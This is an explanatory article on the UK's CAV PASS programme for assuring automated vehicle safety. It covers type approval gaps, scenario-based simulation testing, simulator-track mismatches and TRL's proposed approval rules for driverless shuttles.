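# CAV PASS: the UK programme for assuring the safety and security of automated vehicles

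## Why Britain wanted a new safety process, and the 2019 launch

CAV PASS was a British government programme to build the tests, rules and expertise the government would need before letting vehicles drive themselves on public roads. The name stands for Connected and Automated Vehicles: Process for Assuring Safety and Security, and also appears in official papers as CAVPASS. Ministers announced the programme on 4 September 2019. The Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles (CCAV), a unit shared between the transport and business departments, led it.

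### How Britain keeps ordinary cars safe

British law regulates the car and its driver separately. The car needs type approval, which is official confirmation, before sale, that its design meets set technical requirements. The Law Commissions' *Automated Vehicles*, a summary of a consultation paper from November 2018, describes the process at the time. A manufacturer submitted components and systems for independent testing against standards from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle rules apply well beyond Europe. An approval authority, in Britain the Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA), then checked that each part had been approved, but did not test the vehicle itself. A typical car might need tests on about 70 components and systems, taking 6 to 18 months and costing £350,000 to £500,000. Each car built to the approved design then came with a certificate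 of conformity, which the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA) needed before it could register the car for the first time.

Checks continue once vehicles are in use. Most vehicles more than three years old need an annual roadworthiness test, and the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) monitors defects and oversees recalls.

The driver is subject to different controls: a driving test, a licence, and traffic law that sets the standard of a "competent and careful" driver. The Highway Code explains what that standard means in practice, and the police and courts deal with people who don't meet it.

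### What changes when software drives

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together carry out the whole driving task when switched on, including watching the road and deciding when to brake. The driving test examines a human, so it doesn't measure how well an ADS does these things. Type approval in 2018 did not fill this gap either. The Transport Safety Research Group told the Law Commissions that existing approvals for small production runs "assume a human driver", and so did not evaluate sensing or control systems. *Assuring the safety of connected and autonomous vehicles* (2021), from the government-backed innovation centre Connected Places Catapult, still listed the lack of an assurance system as a significant obstacle to bringing products to market.

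A full car licence also covers motorways, villages and snow, whereas an automated system is designed to work only within its operational design domain (ODD), a specified set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions. The domain might be motorways only, or one city, or speeds under 12 km per hour. An examiner therefore has to check whether the system drives well inside its domain and whether it copes when it reaches the domain's limits. At that point, a highly automated vehicle should bring itself to a safe stop or do something equivalent, but the Law Commissions pointed out in 2018 that no standard defined what would count as safe enough.

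Developers also could not rely on test driving alone to show that a vehicle was safe. Serious crashes are rare per mile, and the Commissions noted that it could take billions of miles of test driving to show a difference in safety between a system and human drivers. Evidence before sale therefore has to come from several sources, and somebody has to judge whether, taken together, it is sufficient.

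That judgement is the purpose of safety assurance, the process of gaining adequate confidence that a product, organisation or system is acceptably safe. Companies do this for themselves, and governments do it on the public's behalf. One of the main tools is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A type approval test checks whether a part meets a requirement that a regulator has already written. A safety case requires more work from the developer, who must identify the dangers and explain how the evidence addresses them. This is useful when nobody yet knows how to write all the requirements, but it also makes the official's assessment harder.

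The Commissions thought international type approval worked well where carmakers added automated features gradually to mass-market cars sold across borders, but less well for driverless shuttles and similar services that would start in one town in small numbers. Type approval did not apply at all if a company fitted an ADS to an ordinary car it had already bought and registered. European law let member states run their own approval for short production runs, at that time up to 100 cars of a type, rising to 250 in September 2020. A developer with an unusual design could ask for a special vehicle order under the Road Traffic Act 1988, but a minister decided each request individually, and there was no structured process for highly automated vehicles.

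Meanwhile, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, mainly an insurance law, required the Secretary of State to keep a list of vehicles capable of safely driving themselves. A minister could hardly put a vehicle on that list responsibly without a scheme for assessing it.

### The trialling code and its limit

The government first addressed the testing of automated vehicles on roads, rather than their sale. It set up CCAV in 2015, and that July the Department for Transport published a code of practice for trials. The terms were permissive. *Connected and Automated Vehicles*, a UK government investment brochure from 2020, says a company could test on any UK road without a permit or a surety bond. The company needed a roadworthy vehicle, insurance, and a driver, inside or outside the vehicle, who was ready, able and willing to resume control.

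The last condition kept the arrangement within existing law but limited what a trial could show. A company that wants to run a driverless service must at some point try the vehicle without constant human supervision. The 2019 update of the code therefore promised a process to support "advanced trials". The Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles' *Code of Practice*, in its current wording from November 2023, acknowledges that such trials "may currently be outside of the law" and asks organisers to contact the Centre as early as possible.

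The code also sets out what the safety case for a trial should contain. The 2023 text defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and the detail in the safety case should be proportionate to the activity. The organiser should describe the vehicles and the area of operation, then give evidence that the trial can run safely with the safety driver on board or at a remote station. The case should also cover the training of safety drivers, responsibilities within the organisation, compliance with the law, and contact with the police, road authorities and other road users. CCAV wants organisers to publish an abridged version. The code adds no legal duties, but failure to follow it may count against an organiser in court.

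BSI, the national standards body, later supplemented the code with PAS 1881, a specification that sets core requirements for managing safety in trials. It helped the people running tests but did not set criteria for deciding when a vehicle was fit to sell.

### What the Law Commissions' respondents wanted

In 2018 the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, Britain's official advisers on law reform, began a joint review of the law on self-driving vehicles at the government's request. Their first consultation paper, published on 8 November 2018, drew 178 responses totalling more than 2,600 pages.

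The paper proposed a national safety assurance scheme. Of the 129 people and organisations who answered the question about it, 108 (84%) agreed, 5 disagreed and 16 gave some other answer, according to *Automated Vehicles* (2019), the Law Commissions' analysis of the responses. Most respondents also supported a ban on unauthorised driving systems (109 of 121) and agreed that each system should have an organisation responsible for its safety (112 of 130).

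The government later described this as overwhelming support for new safety assurance processes. That is fair, but the question covered only systems fitted to vehicles after registration and vehicles built in limited numbers. The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders, the carmakers' trade body, backed the scheme on the understanding that it would not supersede or undermine UNECE rules. Bentley agreed provided that mass-produced cars stayed under the existing system. Several of the objectors wanted the scheme to apply to every automated vehicle, however many a company made.

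Most respondents favoured a mixture of company evidence and outside testing, using simulation, test tracks and roads. Only one thought self-certification by manufacturers would be enough on its own, and others cited the "dieselgate" emissions scandal as a reason not to trust the industry to police itself. On a separate question, 87 of 120 wanted the assurance body to remain responsible for safety after vehicles went into use, partly because vehicles would keep receiving new software. Many also preferred to give the work to the VCA or DVSA instead of creating a new agency.

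The Commissions published the analysis on 19 June 2019, before their review had ended, and concluded from it that an assurance scheme was a priority. They urged the government to take immediate steps on the scheme's institutions, scope and testing methods, with a view to a statutory framework in 2021 or 2022. The law firm Gowling WLG had worried in its response that the scheme would come later than it should if it had to wait for a long review and then legislation.

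### The announcement of 4 September 2019

Eleven weeks after that analysis, George Freeman, the minister of state for the future of transport, announced CAV PASS at the Cenex-Low Carbon Vehicle conference. On the same day he opened the Autonomous Village at Millbrook-Culham, a test facility with 70 km of secure track, a private mobile network and a simulator suite.

In *New system to ensure safety of self-driving vehicles ahead of their sale* (2019), the UK government said it was "developing an assurance system" to make self-driving vehicles safe and secure by design and to minimise defects before testing, sale and wider use. The system would first focus on enabling advanced trials, which might run without a human operator in the loop at all times or assess novel vehicles such as pods and shuttles. The government aimed for it to "eventually" provide assurance for mainstream sale and use.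 Freeman hoped that Britain would set a global benchmark.

The announcement included no technical requirements, budget or completion date, and it did not specify which body would assess vehicles or under what legal power. In the same news story, Joshua Harris of the road safety charity Brake welcomed the plan but insisted on robust testing before the vehicles reached the roads.

Highways Magazine was less impressed. The Department for Transport had already announced in February that its agencies would develop a process for advanced trials, the magazine noted, and had conceded then that the plans were at an early stage. The magazine could not tell whether the work had moved forward significantly since. *UK driverless cars safety scheme in development*, from the law firm Pinsent Masons' news service, reported that the precise requirements were not yet public. Ben Gardner, one of the firm's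 lawyers, nonetheless thought an assurance scheme was a logical way to address safety and public confidence, and wondered whether it might become a blueprint for other countries.

The magazine's doubt seems well founded. The first planned part of CAV PASS was in substance the promise already made in the trialling code, and the news story presented the programme as building on that code. The story did not mention the Law Commissions, but by 2022 the government was describing CAV PASS as a response to their first consultation. The two accounts are compatible, because the commitment on trials came from the code and the consultation gave a much stronger reason to go on to the sale and use of automated vehicles. But assuring vehicles for sale and use was a far larger job than assuring trials, and in September 2019 there was little public sign of how anyone would do it.

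Official descriptions of CAV PASS were ambitious but gave little detail. A ministerial statement issued with the Law Commissions' second consultation, later in 2019, called it a project to create "the world's first safety scheme for self-driving vehicles". The 2020 brochure promised a comprehensive process to support commercial deployment and valued the British industry at up to £62 billion by 2035. The programme was meant to protect road users and to attract investors, who wanted to know what they would have to prove.

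### The aim, and who did the work

According to the UK government's *Connected & Automated Mobility 2025* (2022), CAV PASS was meant to give government, by 2025, the processes, systems and capabilities it needed to assure the safety and cyber resilience of connected and self-driving vehicles. ("Connected" vehicles exchange data with each other or with equipment such as traffic lights.) The programme covered all types of road vehicle, from development and manufacture through use to disposal.

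This scope went well beyond the modified cars and small production runs in the Commissions' question. The programme's work on "capabilities" included training and recruiting people who understand machine learning, because the government needs such staff to judge companies' evidence.

CCAV led a team drawn from several public bodies, most of which already had some part in keeping ordinary vehicles safe:

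- The VCA brought its experience of approving vehicle designs, the DVSA its work on roadworthiness and recalls, and the DVLA its responsibility for registration and driver licences.
- The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber threats, contributed staff, as did Innovate UK, the state agency that funds business research. The Law Commissions also had people on the team.

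The transport department's own agencies helped design the new processes and were to carry them out once the policies were final. This plan matched the preference of many consultation respondents for using existing agencies. Outside contractors did much of the research.

Zenzic, a company that government and industry had created to speed up the development of self-driving technology, coordinated the national network of test sites, which included Millbrook-Culham. Government and industry were putting nearly £200 million into the network. Zenzic and TRL, a transport research organisation, also produced a framework to give the sites a consistent approach to safety cases. Zenzic did not approve vehicles, and a successful test at a partner site did not give a developer the right to sell a vehicle.

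### The Expert Advisory Panel

The Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles (CCAV) added an outside advisory panel in May 2021, nearly two years after the launch. According to CCAV's *Expert Advisory Panel for CAVPASS programme*, the panel was to challenge the programme's strategy, contribute expertise to its projects, give outside views on risks and opportunities that cut across them, and raise the programme's profile. It first met on 16 June 2021 and then quarterly. It advised the programme board and CCAV's senior team but had no power to make decisions.

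CCAV listed six members:

| Member | Position at the time |
|---|---|
| Joanna White | Roads development director, Highways England |
| John McDermid | Professor of software engineering, University of York |
| Matthew Campbell-Hill | Emerging technologies consultant; non-executive director, DVSA |
| Maya Pindeus | Chief executive, Humanising Autonomy |
| Steve Gooding | Director, RAC Foundation |
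| Yoge Patel | Chief executive, Blue Bear Systems |

The group had strong expertise in the safety of autonomous machines. McDermid ran an international programme on the subject, and Patel had worked on unmanned systems for more than 30 years. Pindeus's company worked on how machines understand people.

CCAV called the six "experts outside government", although some had links to government. Campbell-Hill sat on the board of one of the partner agencies, Highways England was a government-owned company, and Gooding had been a director-general at the Department for Transport. None of the six came from a carmaker, an insurer or a group representing pedestrians or cyclists, though CCAV could still hear from such groups through consultations and meetings. The panel has since dropped CAVPASS from its title, and CCAV now consults the panel on implementing the Automated Vehicles Act 2024.

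## Testing driving systems in simulated scenarios, 2021 to 2024

Much of the early research around CAV PASS concerned simulation, which can show how a driving system behaves before it is used on public roads.

### Why test miles are weak evidence

The Law Commissions had already warned that proving automated vehicles safe by test driving could take billions of miles. The University of Warwick's *Accelerating the safe deployment of automated driving technologies* cites an estimate by RAND, an American research institute, that it would take 11 billion miles to show that automated vehicles are 20% safer than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would cover about 22 million miles a year, so they would need roughly 500 years to drive that far.

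*Certification of Highly Automated Vehicles for Use on UK Roads* (Koopman, Hierons and Khastgir, 2019), a paper from the driverless-car company FiveAI, puts the British rate in 2016 at one police-reported accident every 2.4 million miles. Testers learn very little from most miles, since a mature system will nearly always cope with an empty road. They also have to restart the mile count when engineers change the software to fix a fault, because the change may break something that used to work.

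A tester on a public road cannot make another driver cut in repeatedly at exactly the same distance. Koopman and colleagues thought some mileage figures could also do harm. California, for example, required companies to report how far their cars drove between interventions by the safety driver, which gave companies a reason to discourage interventions.

### From a road description to a test result

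Scenario-based testing instead checks which situations a system can handle. A scenario is a short, defined traffic situation, such as a car cutting in from the next lane. This example shows how the method works, using illustrative numbers.

1. The developer defines the operational design domain, for example motorways, in daylight, at up to 60 km/h. PAS 1883, a BSI specification, supplies a standard vocabulary for the scenery, the weather and the moving traffic.
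2. Testers generate scenarios that could arise inside that domain. They draw on crash records, road footage, existing regulations and expert analysis of hazards. A plain description such as "a slower car moves into the gap ahead" is a functional scenario.
3. They choose the quantities that matter and give each a range, which makes a logical scenario. Here there are five: the speed of each car, the gap when the other car starts to move across, its sideways speed, and the grip of the road. Fixing a value for every quantity gives a concrete scenario. With ten values for each of the five, there are 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 100,000 concrete cases.
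4. A simulator runs the cases. At 20 seconds each, one computer working in real time would need 23 days, and a hundred computers would need less than six hours.
5. Software scores the driving, because nobody could watch 100,000 runs.
6. Testers repeat some of the cases on a track with a real car. If the real car brakes later than the simulated one, the cases they didn't repeat become doubtful too.

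One common score is time-to-collision, the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. Suppose the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and the other car pulls in 20 metres ahead at 42 km/h. The gap closes at 18 km/h, or 5 metres per second, so the cars will collide in 20 ÷ 5 = 4 seconds if neither changes speed. Gentle braking is enough to prevent that, but with a gap of 5 metres the time-to-collision would be only one second.

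A useful test has to measure side distance as well as time-to-collision, and somebody has to think of that beforehand. If the automated car drives level with a cyclist, at the same speed and half a metre to the side, a cyclist who swerves round a pothole will hit the car. The run still looks perfect on time-to-collision, which is infinite because the gap isn't closing. Under the Highway Code, drivers should leave at least 1.5 metres when overtaking a cyclist at up to 30 mph.

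### Turning scores into a pass or a fail

The Department for Transport had worked on scoring before CertiCAV, the main simulation project of 2021. In 2019 and 2020 it led MUSICC, a prototype library of test scenarios for regulators, with Connected Places Catapult. The Catapult's *Multi User Scenario Catalogue for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* explains that a system might one day have to show how it performs in these scenarios before release to market. More than 50 organisations in 12 countries tried the library.

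Testing with the library required a way to judge how systems performed. Two of the Catapult's engineers, Myers and Saigol (2020), proposed five expectations in *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*. A system should never cause a collision, and it should allow for unreasonable behaviour by others, obey traffic rules, leave reasonable safety margins and drive considerately.

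They made some of these absolute. A system fails if the automated car crashes in even one run where everyone else behaves reasonably. They wanted to judge the rest by severity over many runs, because a rigid rule about gaps would penalise a car that correctly chose to follow too closely for a moment to avoid a crash.

For the second kind of test, the regulator sets a tolerable rate for each level of harm. Dividing that rate by how often a situation arises gives the share of those situations that may end in that harm. If the regulator tolerates one serious crash in 10 million hours of driving, and other vehicles cut in twice an hour, then no more than one cut-in in 20 million may end in a serious crash.

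Simulated tests have part of the same problem as test miles. Myers and Saigol considered a limit of one severe outcome in 10 million tests and a system that had none in 10 million simulated tests. A system whose true rate was exactly at the limit would get that result by luck 37% of the time, so the result doesn't prove that the system is safe. Meeting the usual 5% significance level would take about 30 million tests without a severe outcome. Two severe outcomes in 10 million tests wouldn't prove that the system was unsafe either.

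Their remedies were to concentrate on demanding scenarios and, where serious crashes were too rare to measure, to count minor lapses such as reduced safety margins. Counting minor lapses is an idea from workplace safety, where minor accidents are thought to rise and fall with major ones, but this pattern might not hold for software.

### CertiCAV

Myers and Saigol largely left the content of the rules and the acceptable level of risk to CertiCAV. Connected Places Catapult carried out CertiCAV for the Department for Transport, in partnership with WMG, an engineering department at the University of Warwick.

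In March 2021 the project produced an open-source software framework that downloads scenarios from a database, runs them in a driving simulator and evaluates the results. In Connected Places Catapult's *Getting safety metrics right for connected and autonomous vehicles*, Zeyn Saigol, the technical lead, said it was becoming clear that collisions and time-to-collision were "by themselves, inadequate metrics" of safety. He added that people were starting to look at more sophisticated measures, but that a deep understanding of the problems came from implementing them.

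The June 2021 assurance paper covered the wider process, and Connected Places Catapult picked out several new ideas in it, including a behaviour library and a behaviour code. These are, roughly, a catalogue of what a vehicle must be able to do and a set of rules for doing it. Both depend on the operational design domain, so a motorway system would need different entries from a town shuttle.

The paper also called for a specification of the "supersystem", because a vehicle without a driver may depend on a control room, a data link and a maintenance crew, and a test of the vehicle alone would miss failures in any of them. Deployment risk classes were meant to distinguish planned uses by risk, since a few slow shuttles on one route pose less danger than thousands of cars on motorways.

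The project turned safety goals and existing road rules into requirements based on things a computer could measure. In the cyclist example, the goal of not endangering cyclists and the Highway Code's advice on how much space to leave them would lead to a minimum side distance at each speed.

The Catapult called CertiCAV a "thought-piece" that did not offer authoritative recommendations or necessarily represent the department's views. It hoped the paper would supply foundations for an assurance scheme under CAV PASS, but the proposals were not government policy, and a developer in 2021 could not have treated them as the standard for passing a system.

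### Scenario libraries and the gaps in them

WMG also worked on scenario generation, selection and coverage, one of five work packages in the department's research on low-speed driverless vehicles. Coverage means how much of the operational design domain the tests have explored.

The University of Warwick's *Projects and initiatives* describes two ways of generating scenarios. Researchers can work from data, such as Britain's police collision records, or from knowledge, by analysing how a system's parts might interact dangerously even when none has failed. They then use coverage analysis to search the ranges of values again for failures that earlier runs missed.

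Officials need to be able to read a scenario and see what it tests, while simulators need exact positions, speeds and triggers. WMG developed a Scenario Description Language with different levels of detail for these uses. Converting its descriptions into common file formats, such as OpenSCENARIO for events and OpenDRIVE for road layouts, lets different simulators run the same test. A conversion error would change the test, possibly without anyone noticing.

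WMG keeps its scenarios in the Safety Pool database, which it set up with the company Deepen AI. In May 2022 the university called it the world's largest public scenario database, and it now says the database holds more than 250,000 scenarios. That number is hard to interpret on its own, because the cut-in example produced 100,000 concrete cases. A newer project for the Department for Transport is adding background traffic, scenarios reconstructed from real incidents, and better tools for searching by operating conditions.

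No library of driving scenarios will ever be complete. If a hundred drivers listed a hundred challenging situations, another group would then add many new ones, according to *Taxonomy of Scenarios for Automated Driving* (2017), published by Transport Systems Catapult, the predecessor of Connected Places Catapult. The taxonomy mostly treated problems singly but noted that they can occur together, as when bad weather coincides with an obstruction and with people fleeing their cars on foot.

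Koopman and colleagues accepted that the search for requirements never ends, because the real world keeps changing. They wanted to test vehicles on the road mainly to find situations missing from the library and turn each one into a new test. This seems a better use of road testing than counting miles, though vehicles will still meet some situations before the testers have thought of them.

### Rules that call for judgement

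The UK government said in 2022 that work was under way on a structure for describing Highway Code rules so that developers and testers could use them. Some rules are easy to convert. For example, a speed limit is already a number, and software can check whether a car stopped at a red light.

Other rules depend on judgement. The taxonomy's examples include overtaking an unsteady cyclist on a hill and crossing a solid white line to get round an obstruction. Drivers use what the taxonomy calls common sense in such cases, and different manufacturers might program their vehicles to respond differently. Human drivers also break rules to avoid crashes, and Myers and Saigol noted that prosecutors would not typically pursue them for it.

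FiveAI had proposed a "Digital Highway Code", a detailed and measurable specification of good driving in a wide range of situations. Myers and Saigol thought the idea was powerful but far from ready. They preferred to write criteria for each scenario, which is easier because the tester already knows the circumstances. But this approach relies on the judgement of whoever writes the criteria, and two people may disagree about when it is safe to pass a cyclist.

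WMG later joined DORA, a project with the testing company IDIADA, funded by Innovate UK. DORA aims to turn the phrase "careful and competent driver", which also became central to the legal safety standard, into measurable criteria drawn from human driving data. The University of Warwick still describes the lack of clear methods for this as a gap in regulation.

### Simulators against test tracks

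Two projects coordinated by Zenzic tested how far people could rely on the simulators themselves. *Interoperable Simulation* (Soltani, 2022) describes an attempt to link simulators in different parts of the country, on the grounds that no single tool could run tests of the necessary scale and complexity. Ford supplied an automatic emergency braking system to test. In one exercise, the project connected a pedestrian simulator at the University of Leeds to the laboratory of UTAC, which runs the Millbrook proving ground, so that a real person's movements could feed into the braking test in real time. Other partners made scenarios from road footage and scored the results.

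The link worked. The Department for Transport, VCA and DVSA all sat on the project's advisory group. But emergency braking only assists a human driver, so the project provided little evidence about systems that do all the driving. Soltani recommended thorough study of the results' accuracy and validity, and of the method's reliability for certification. A companion report from Zenzic (2022) distinguished validating a simulation from testing a driving system. A regulator needs both, because a car can pass every simulated test even if the simulator models its brakes incorrectly.

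The other project, a trial consumer safety rating, produced clearer evidence on this point. Zenzic (2021) announced its funding in September 2021, and Thatcham Research, the insurers' research centre, led it. The project began with automated lane keeping systems, which at that time could drive a car within its motorway lane at up to 60 km/h. No car with such a system was publicly available, so the team used a Toyota C-HR with adaptive cruise control and emergency braking. A supplier that had designed the car's radar, camera and brakes ran the virtual tests with WMG's help.

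Leggett and Calcroft (2022), in *Consumer Safety Confidence Framework*, compared simulation and track in two situations:

| Situation | In simulation | On the track |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-out: the car in front changes lane and reveals a stationary vehicle | The car avoided a collision after sharp braking | Similar, although stopping distances were longer and peak braking was weaker |
| Cut-in with a shorter time margin | The car generally avoided a collision | The car often failed to brake reliably and the driver had to intervene |
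| Cut-in with a longer time margin | The car avoided a collision | The car avoided a collision in most cases |

The mismatch in the harder cut-ins is worrying because the simulator made the system look better than it did on the track. Leggett and Calcroft suggested that the simulated radar detected the other vehicle under ideal conditions. The soft dummy car used on the track was certified for its radar signature from the front and rear, but not yet from the side, which is the part a radar mostly detects during a cut-in. So the dummy may explain part of the difference. The team had also assembled its virtual car from separate components instead of using a complete, validated model.

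Track results also varied somewhat. Thatcham's early runs suggested a limit to the car's performance in the cut-out, but the car then did better in tests at HORIBA MIRA and UTAC. The simulator produced the same result every time, which is convenient but doesn't show that the result is correct.

Leggett and Calcroft nonetheless considered the concept proved. That is reasonable for the cut-out, but the cut-in results give little reason to trust a simulator without track checks. Under their draft rating, manufacturers would run most of the virtual tests, because they have the best models and are unlikely to share them, and independent testers would spot-check the results on a track. Hardly anyone wanted self-certification alone when the Law Commissions consulted, so the spot checks would be very important.

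A manufacturer could avoid rain tests by excluding rain from its system's operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is designed to work. The draft rating therefore capped the score at the share of listed conditions the manufacturer claimed to cover, so a system covering 70% of the list could score at most 70%. Tests then checked whether the claims were true.

### Sensors in rain and fog

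The lane-keeping tests did not simulate weather. CCAV was paying for separate work on weather by the Met Office (the national weather service) and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL, the national measurement institute). Their collaboration began with the *Proof of Concept Study* (2020), which proposed a framework for testing how sensors degrade in different weather.

An operational design domain that includes "heavy rain" is of little use unless someone knows how hard the rain can fall before a sensor can no longer detect a pedestrian. The partners therefore built an outdoor testbed at Cardington in Bedfordshire. According to Richard Dudley of NPL, it is 250 metres long and collects data on lidar (which measures distance with laser light), radar and cameras in rain, fog and bright sun.

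Simulators need these measurements. The National Physical Laboratory's *Assuring autonomous systems* explains that a virtual test has to reproduce both the physical conditions and the way sensors perform in them. A simulator might, for example, display realistic fog but fail to model its effect on the virtual lidar.

By May 2024 the work had become the Sensor Assurance Framework, which the Met Office's *How do autonomous vehicles react to the weather* (2024) described as yet to be fully developed. An accompanying paper, the Met Office and National Physical Laboratory's *Assessing the ODD of AV perception sensors with confidence* (2024), argued that safe operation requires quantifying how weather affects sensors within the operational design domain.

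### Training the VCA's engineers

The VCA hired WMG to build on the scenario work package and prepare training for VCA engineers on how to audit a company's safety management and assess a system's performance. WMG would also demonstrate its method on several uses. The method could cover lane keeping and other systems.

The Department for Transport paid the University of Warwick £126,000 for a year's work from November 2023 under a contract that appears to cover this project (*Short Form Contract for the Supply of Goods and/or Services*, 2023). The university describes the training as foundational and says a possible second phase would cover specific type approvals.

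## Approval rules, trials without a safety driver and cyber security, 2021 to 2024

The scenario work at Warwick was part of a larger study that CAV PASS began in summer 2021 to prepare approval rules for low-speed automated vehicles (LSAVs). These are driverless pods, shuttles and delivery vehicles with a top speed of 20 mph.

### Why the programme began with slow vehicles

The UK government started with low-speed automated vehicles (LSAVs) because companies were keen to deploy them in Britain, the rules would have to suit local conditions, and there was little international regulation. A UN regulation already covered cars with automated lane keeping systems, but there was none for pods without a steering wheel. Low speed makes some of the engineering easier because the vehicle can stop in a short distance, but LSAVs would mostly run where there are many pedestrians and cyclists.

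The study had five work packages:

- Package 1 dealt with the safety of the automated driving system. HORIBA MIRA, a vehicle engineering and testing company, led it with the University of York, TRL and the driverless-car company Five.
- Package 2 turned the relevant Highway Code rules into a codified set of behaviours.
- Package 3 was the scenario work, to which WMG contributed.
- Package 4 covered everything about the vehicle except the driving system, and TRL carried it out.
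- Package 5 looked at how to monitor the driving system's safety in use.

### Rules for a vehicle with no driver's seat

*GB LSAV Approval Scheme* (Edwards, Seidl and Edwards, 2022), a TRL report, set out rules for electric vehicles with at least four wheels and no steering wheel, pedals or gear selector. Passenger vehicles could weigh up to 5,000 kg when loaded and goods vehicles up to 3,500 kg. They would keep to a fixed route or area, on roads with speed limits of up to 30 mph. TRL excluded vehicles that could not exceed 10 mph because they would hold up traffic and tempt other drivers to overtake badly.

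Existing law did not cover some of these designs. A shuttle with six seats and standing room could not be classed as a car, because the car category excludes standing passengers, or as a minibus, because that category requires ten seats. Vehicles with a top speed of 25 km/h or less fell outside the main approval law. TRL therefore proposed two new categories, Passenger LSAV and Goods LSAV. It separated them by whether the vehicle has places for people, because many requirements exist only to protect occupants.

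TRL's guiding principle was "at least equivalent safety", meaning that, apart from its driving system, an LSAV should protect people at least as well as vehicles already used in similar settings do. The team collected 132 technical items, mostly from existing approval law, and proposed applying 66 of them to passenger vehicles and 54 to goods vehicles. It left out mirrors and windscreen wipers, for example, because they help a human driver to see.

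Many of the remaining rules needed rewording. In *Adapting Approval Regulations to Accommodate Automated Vehicles*, Seidl, Edwards and colleagues describe searching the regulations for words such as "driver", "pull", "button" and "forward", then checking the texts by hand. "Forward" is ambiguous for some shuttles because they drive equally well in both directions. They would read the braking regulation's references to full application of the brake control as the driving system commanding maximum braking. A fault that now lights a red warning lamp would instead send the system an electronic signal.

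TRL had to write new requirements for a few hazards. One was that a shuttle might tip over more easily if its batteries were on the roof to keep the floor low. TRL proposed a static stability factor of more than 1.0, a limit that Edwards and colleagues called pragmatic. The factor is the distance between the left and right wheels divided by twice the height of the centre of gravity. A vehicle with wheels 1.5 metres apart and a centre of gravity 0.6 metres above the ground has a factor of 1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 1.25 and passes. Raising the centre of gravity to 0.8 metres reduces the factor to 1.5 ÷ 1.6 = 0.94, and the vehicle fails.

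Pedestrian protection was harder, because the standard test assumes a car with a long bonnet and many shuttles have a flat front. TRL wanted manufacturers to show, by tests or reasoned argument, that their vehicles would protect a pedestrian's head at least as well as the principles of the existing rule require. The proposed head injury limit was stricter than the one for cars, which allows a higher injury score over a third of the test area. There would be no leg test until someone developed a suitable one.

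The approval process itself had six steps, which TRL adapted from existing British schemes:

1. The manufacturer chooses a scheme, either for a small production run or for individual vehicles.
2. The manufacturer and the approval authority settle which requirements apply.
3. The manufacturer gathers evidence of compliance and submits it.
4. The authority decides whether the vehicle complies.
5. Any additional checks follow.
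6. The authority grants approval.

TRL suggested starting with small production runs so that few vehicles would be on the road if monitoring revealed a problem. Some people it consulted replied that a small fleet might not produce enough data to reveal one. TRL accepted that unlimited production from the start was a possible, less cautious alternative.

### Standing passengers

Shuttle operators want standing passengers because people can get on and off quickly. The danger is that an automated vehicle may brake hard for a pedestrian and throw them over. TRL proposed two crashworthiness approval levels, and the manufacturer would choose between them:

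| | Reduced level | Standard level |
|---|---|---|
| Standing passengers | Allowed, with handrails or handholds | Not allowed |
| Seats | May face sideways; exposed seats need a guard or a lap belt | Forward or rear facing, with three-point belts and head restraints |
| Crash tests | None | Impacts at 50 km/h to the front, rear and side |
| Where the vehicle may run | Low-risk places, such as separated lanes or a campus | All the environments in the study |

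This is unusual, because approval of an ordinary car doesn't depend on where its owner will drive it. TRL also made an exception for shuttles that weigh more than 3,500 kg and have their lowest seat more than about 80 cm above the ground. These could meet the reduced level and still run on any road in the study's scope. A heavy vehicle slows less violently in a crash, and a car would mostly hit it below the passengers. City buses already operate on the same basis.

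One of the experts TRL consulted objected to the principle of matching the safety of current vehicles, and wanted to ban standing passengers. The expert cited research in which 64.3% of serious injuries to bus occupants in Great Britain came from incidents without a collision, with emergency braking a main cause. The objection is strong because "equivalent" safety would carry over a known weakness of buses into vehicles that are supposed to brake promptly for pedestrians. TRL kept the two levels but listed a ban as something to consider later. Other experts doubted whether anyone could define a low-risk place precisely, or whether enough shuttles would run in such places to justify the extra complexity.

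TRL had no directly relevant collision data on which to base these choices, because low-speed vehicles were not in widespread use. It relied on data from other vehicles and on expert judgement. It consulted seven organisations: two developers, three research or test organisations, a supplier and a motor trade association. None represented passengers, pedestrians or disabled people. Edwards and colleagues recommended a trial approval of a real vehicle to find out whether the process worked.

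### Extending the rules to faster vehicles

The draft European scheme of 2022 already covered faster vehicles, including shuttles on motorways. TRL warned that manufacturers would want to sell one design in both markets, so a very different British scheme would add to their costs.

The Department for Transport awarded TRL £200,000 for a second study, from February 2023 to January 2024 (*Contract Award*, 2023). *GB Approval Standards for Automated Vehicles* (Seidl, Edwards and Hynd, 2024) extended the proposals to cars, buses and goods vehicles of all sizes, with any kind of engine or motor and without the 20 mph limit. It kept the existing categories for these vehicles and added a letter, A for a vehicle without driver controls or D for a dual-mode vehicle that a person can also drive. LSAVs stayed separate, but now came in several sizes and could have a top speed as low as just over 6 km/h.

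The study also created categories for small electric delivery vehicles with three or four wheels, which could weigh up to 600 kg and travel at up to 90 km/h. TRL noted that these might need protection for pedestrians, but the contract did not cover this or wheelchair-accessible vehicles. The omission of wheelchair-accessible vehicles is significant because ministers promoted self-driving services partly for people with limited mobility. This time TRL consulted five experts.

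### Safety cases for the vehicle and the route

Meeting TRL's rules would show that a shuttle had sound brakes, but not that its software applied them at the right time. HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2023) addresses the driving system. The team finished the full 300-plus-page report in July 2022, and *Horiba MIRA and partners publish guidelines for automated vehicles* (Brook-Jones, 2023) reported its release in August 2023. One contributor, John McDermid of York, also sat on the CAV PASS advisory panel.

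Under the team's approach, a manufacturer would submit a report on the vehicle's safety case, and an operator would submit one on the safety case for the service. Both would have to show how their organisations manage safety, including how they train staff and deal with fatigue. The team rejected a fixed list of tests because the technology was changing quickly and nobody had settled on a standard method.

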